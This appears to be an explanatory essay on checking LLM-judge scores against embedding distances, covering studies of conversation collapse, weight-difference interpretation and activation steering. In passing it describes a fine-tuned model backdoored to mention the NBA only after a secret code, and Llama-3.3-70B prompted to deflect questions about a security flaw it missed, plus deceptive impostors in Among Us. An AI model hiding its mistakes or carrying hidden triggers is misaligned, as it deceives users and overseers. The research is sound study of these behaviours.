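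The claim of collapse is mainly about how far each conversation moves from its own beginning, so those 13 or so pairs are the most relevant, but they are too few to give a reliable correlation. The other pairs are more relevant to the claim's second part, that separate conversations stay close together, although that part compares conversations by the same model.

The judges also rated whether each pair had the same main topic, on a scale from 1 to 3. For Claude Opus 5, distance correlated slightly more strongly with this rating (−0.731) than with the rating for meaning (−0.717). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the correlation with topic was −0.751. Topic could therefore explain much of the correlation between distance and the meaning ratings. The judges were told that two texts can share a topic and still take different positions, but the scale had no separate score for contradiction. The team could draw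 a new sample of pairs from within single conversations and check whether distance still correlates with the judges' ratings.

The sample also left out the strangest texts that Kong and colleagues measured. They tried 13 ways of making the conversations more varied, but took the validation pairs only from ordinary conversations. When they raised the temperature of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 0 to 2, its writing broke down into fragments of words and code. The average distance between its separate conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02, as if the conversations had become almost identical.

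In another test, Kong and colleagues trained a Qwen model to produce more varied text, and the distance between its conversations rose. They rightly didn't count this as an improvement, because each conversation was repeating its own nonsense, but they could tell only by reading the transcripts. The distance's good agreement with judges on ordinary writing didn't predict how it would behave on gibberish.

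### Using a distance to check a judge

Researchers can also use embedding distances to check a judge's scores. This works best when both are supposed to measure similarity of topic, as in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* by Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025). They trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning changed. One model, for example, referred to the NBA only when a message began with a secret code. The add-on had to name that hidden topic, and OpenAI's o4-mini rated how close its guess was, from 1 to 5. For one small Qwen model, the average rating was 4.76.

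Embedding similarity is a sensible check on ratings like these because the texts are only a few words long and a 5 given to two unrelated topics would be easy to spot. The comparison might also reveal oddities in the scale. The judge's instructions give "Movies" and "Cinema" as an example of a 4, but "Economic Inequality" and "Wealth Inequality" as an example of a 5, although the first pair is arguably closer in meaning.

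The check would be weaker for the second task in Goel and colleagues' study, where the add-on had to reproduce a news headline. One headline reported that a dragon boat race in Vancouver had thrilled the crowds. If the add-on had answered that the race disappointed the crowds, most encoders would probably still place the two sentences close together. If the judge missed the mistake, the small distance would then seem to confirm its verdict.

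*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used distances to support a judge's scores for honesty and compassion. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal numbers while it writes. In the honesty test, the researchers used a system prompt to tell Llama-3.3-70B that it had made a particular mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and should deflect questions about it. They then steered the model back towards honesty. A judge model, GPT-oss-120B, scored the answers from 0 to 100.

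Steering worked best around layer 26 of the model's 80 layers, where honesty scores reached roughly 62 to 77. Herbster and colleagues also measured how similar the steered answers were to the model's answers when it is told to be honest. These similarities supported the same choice of layer, which the researchers take as independent evidence that the improvement isn't an artefact of the judging.

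The agreement is evidence that the judge's scores aren't arbitrary, since we would not expect arbitrary scores to peak where the answers most resemble honest ones. But two features of the test make agreement easy. First, an honest answer has to mention the security flaw while a deflecting one can avoid it, so vocabulary alone largely separates them. Second, poorly chosen steering can damage the text, which would both lower the judge's score and move the embedding away from the honest answers. The two measures could then agree about which layers are bad without either detecting honesty.

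As another check, the team had the judge compare answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. This can reveal a problem with the scoring scale but not a bias in the judge, because GPT-oss-120B was the judge both times.

Game results are a more independent check because they don't depend on a judge's rating or an encoder. In *Among Us*, a few impostors try to deceive the other players, called crewmates. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors towards honesty, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with one method and 80% with another. Steering might also have made the impostors play worse in other ways, but that weakness is different from those affecting the judge and the distance.

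### When the judge and the encoder share an error

A high correlation between a judge and a distance is good evidence only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose that each score has a variance of 1. In both, 0.3 of this comes from real disagreement between the answers, 0.5 from something else that both respond to, such as topic, and 0.2 from errors of their own. If these parts are independent, then

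correlation between judge and distance = 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.80

correlation of either one with real disagreement = √0.3 = 0.55

Now suppose the distances and the judge scores share only real disagreement, which accounts for 0.8 of the variance in each. They still correlate at 0.80, but each correlates with real disagreement at √0.8, or about 0.89. A researcher who sees only the 0.80 can't tell which situation applies.

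Kong and colleagues' results may reflect a shared influence on their encoder, text-embedding-3-large, and one of their judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which come from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol's meaning ratings correlated more strongly with the encoder's distances (0.861, ignoring the sign) than with Claude Opus 5's ratings of the same pairs (0.782). This is far from proof, because Claude's ratings may have been noisier, but it is still a reason to choose a judge and an encoder from different companies.

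Zhou and colleagues did this in their main check, using a DeepSeek judge for a Qwen encoder. When they later tested whether the trained model's correct solutions had become more varied, they used a Qwen judge. It found different approaches in 11.1% of pairs before training and 22.2% afterwards, based on only 25 and 51 pairs. The trained model and the encoder used in its reward were also Qwen models.

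Using judges from several companies may not solve the problem. Mukherjee and colleagues (June 2026) found that on scoring guides that call for opinion rather than fact, LLM judges reached only 58% to 66% of human agreement, although they agreed with one another. A researcher who added more judges to such a study could mistake their consensus for accuracy. An embedding distance that agreed with all of them might only reflect whatever the judges had in common.

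LLM judges and embeddings differ most when one text reverses the meaning of another. In Baral's test on legal sentences, the LLM judge responded about ten times as strongly as the embeddings did when a small edit changed the legal meaning. So if a judge and an embedding distance disagree about a pair of answers that may contradict each other, the judge is more likely to be right.

Omissions are more worrying because both methods tend to miss them. Fox and colleagues found that judges tended to do so in the medical notes. If one chatbot leaves out an awkward fact, the distance will probably be small and the judge may well call the answers equivalent. Because the two methods agree, a researcher would then have less reason to read the answers and would be less likely to find the omission.

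One way around shared errors is to test both methods on pairs whose difference is known in advance. Zhou and colleagues' 300 reworded solutions provide half of such a test. The rewording is meant to preserve the reasoning, and the average distance from the originals is 0.166. The other half would be 300 copies that keep the original wording except for one step, changed so that the argument fails. If those copies were closer to the originals than the rewordings are, the distance would depend more on wording than on reasoning, regardless of what any judge said.
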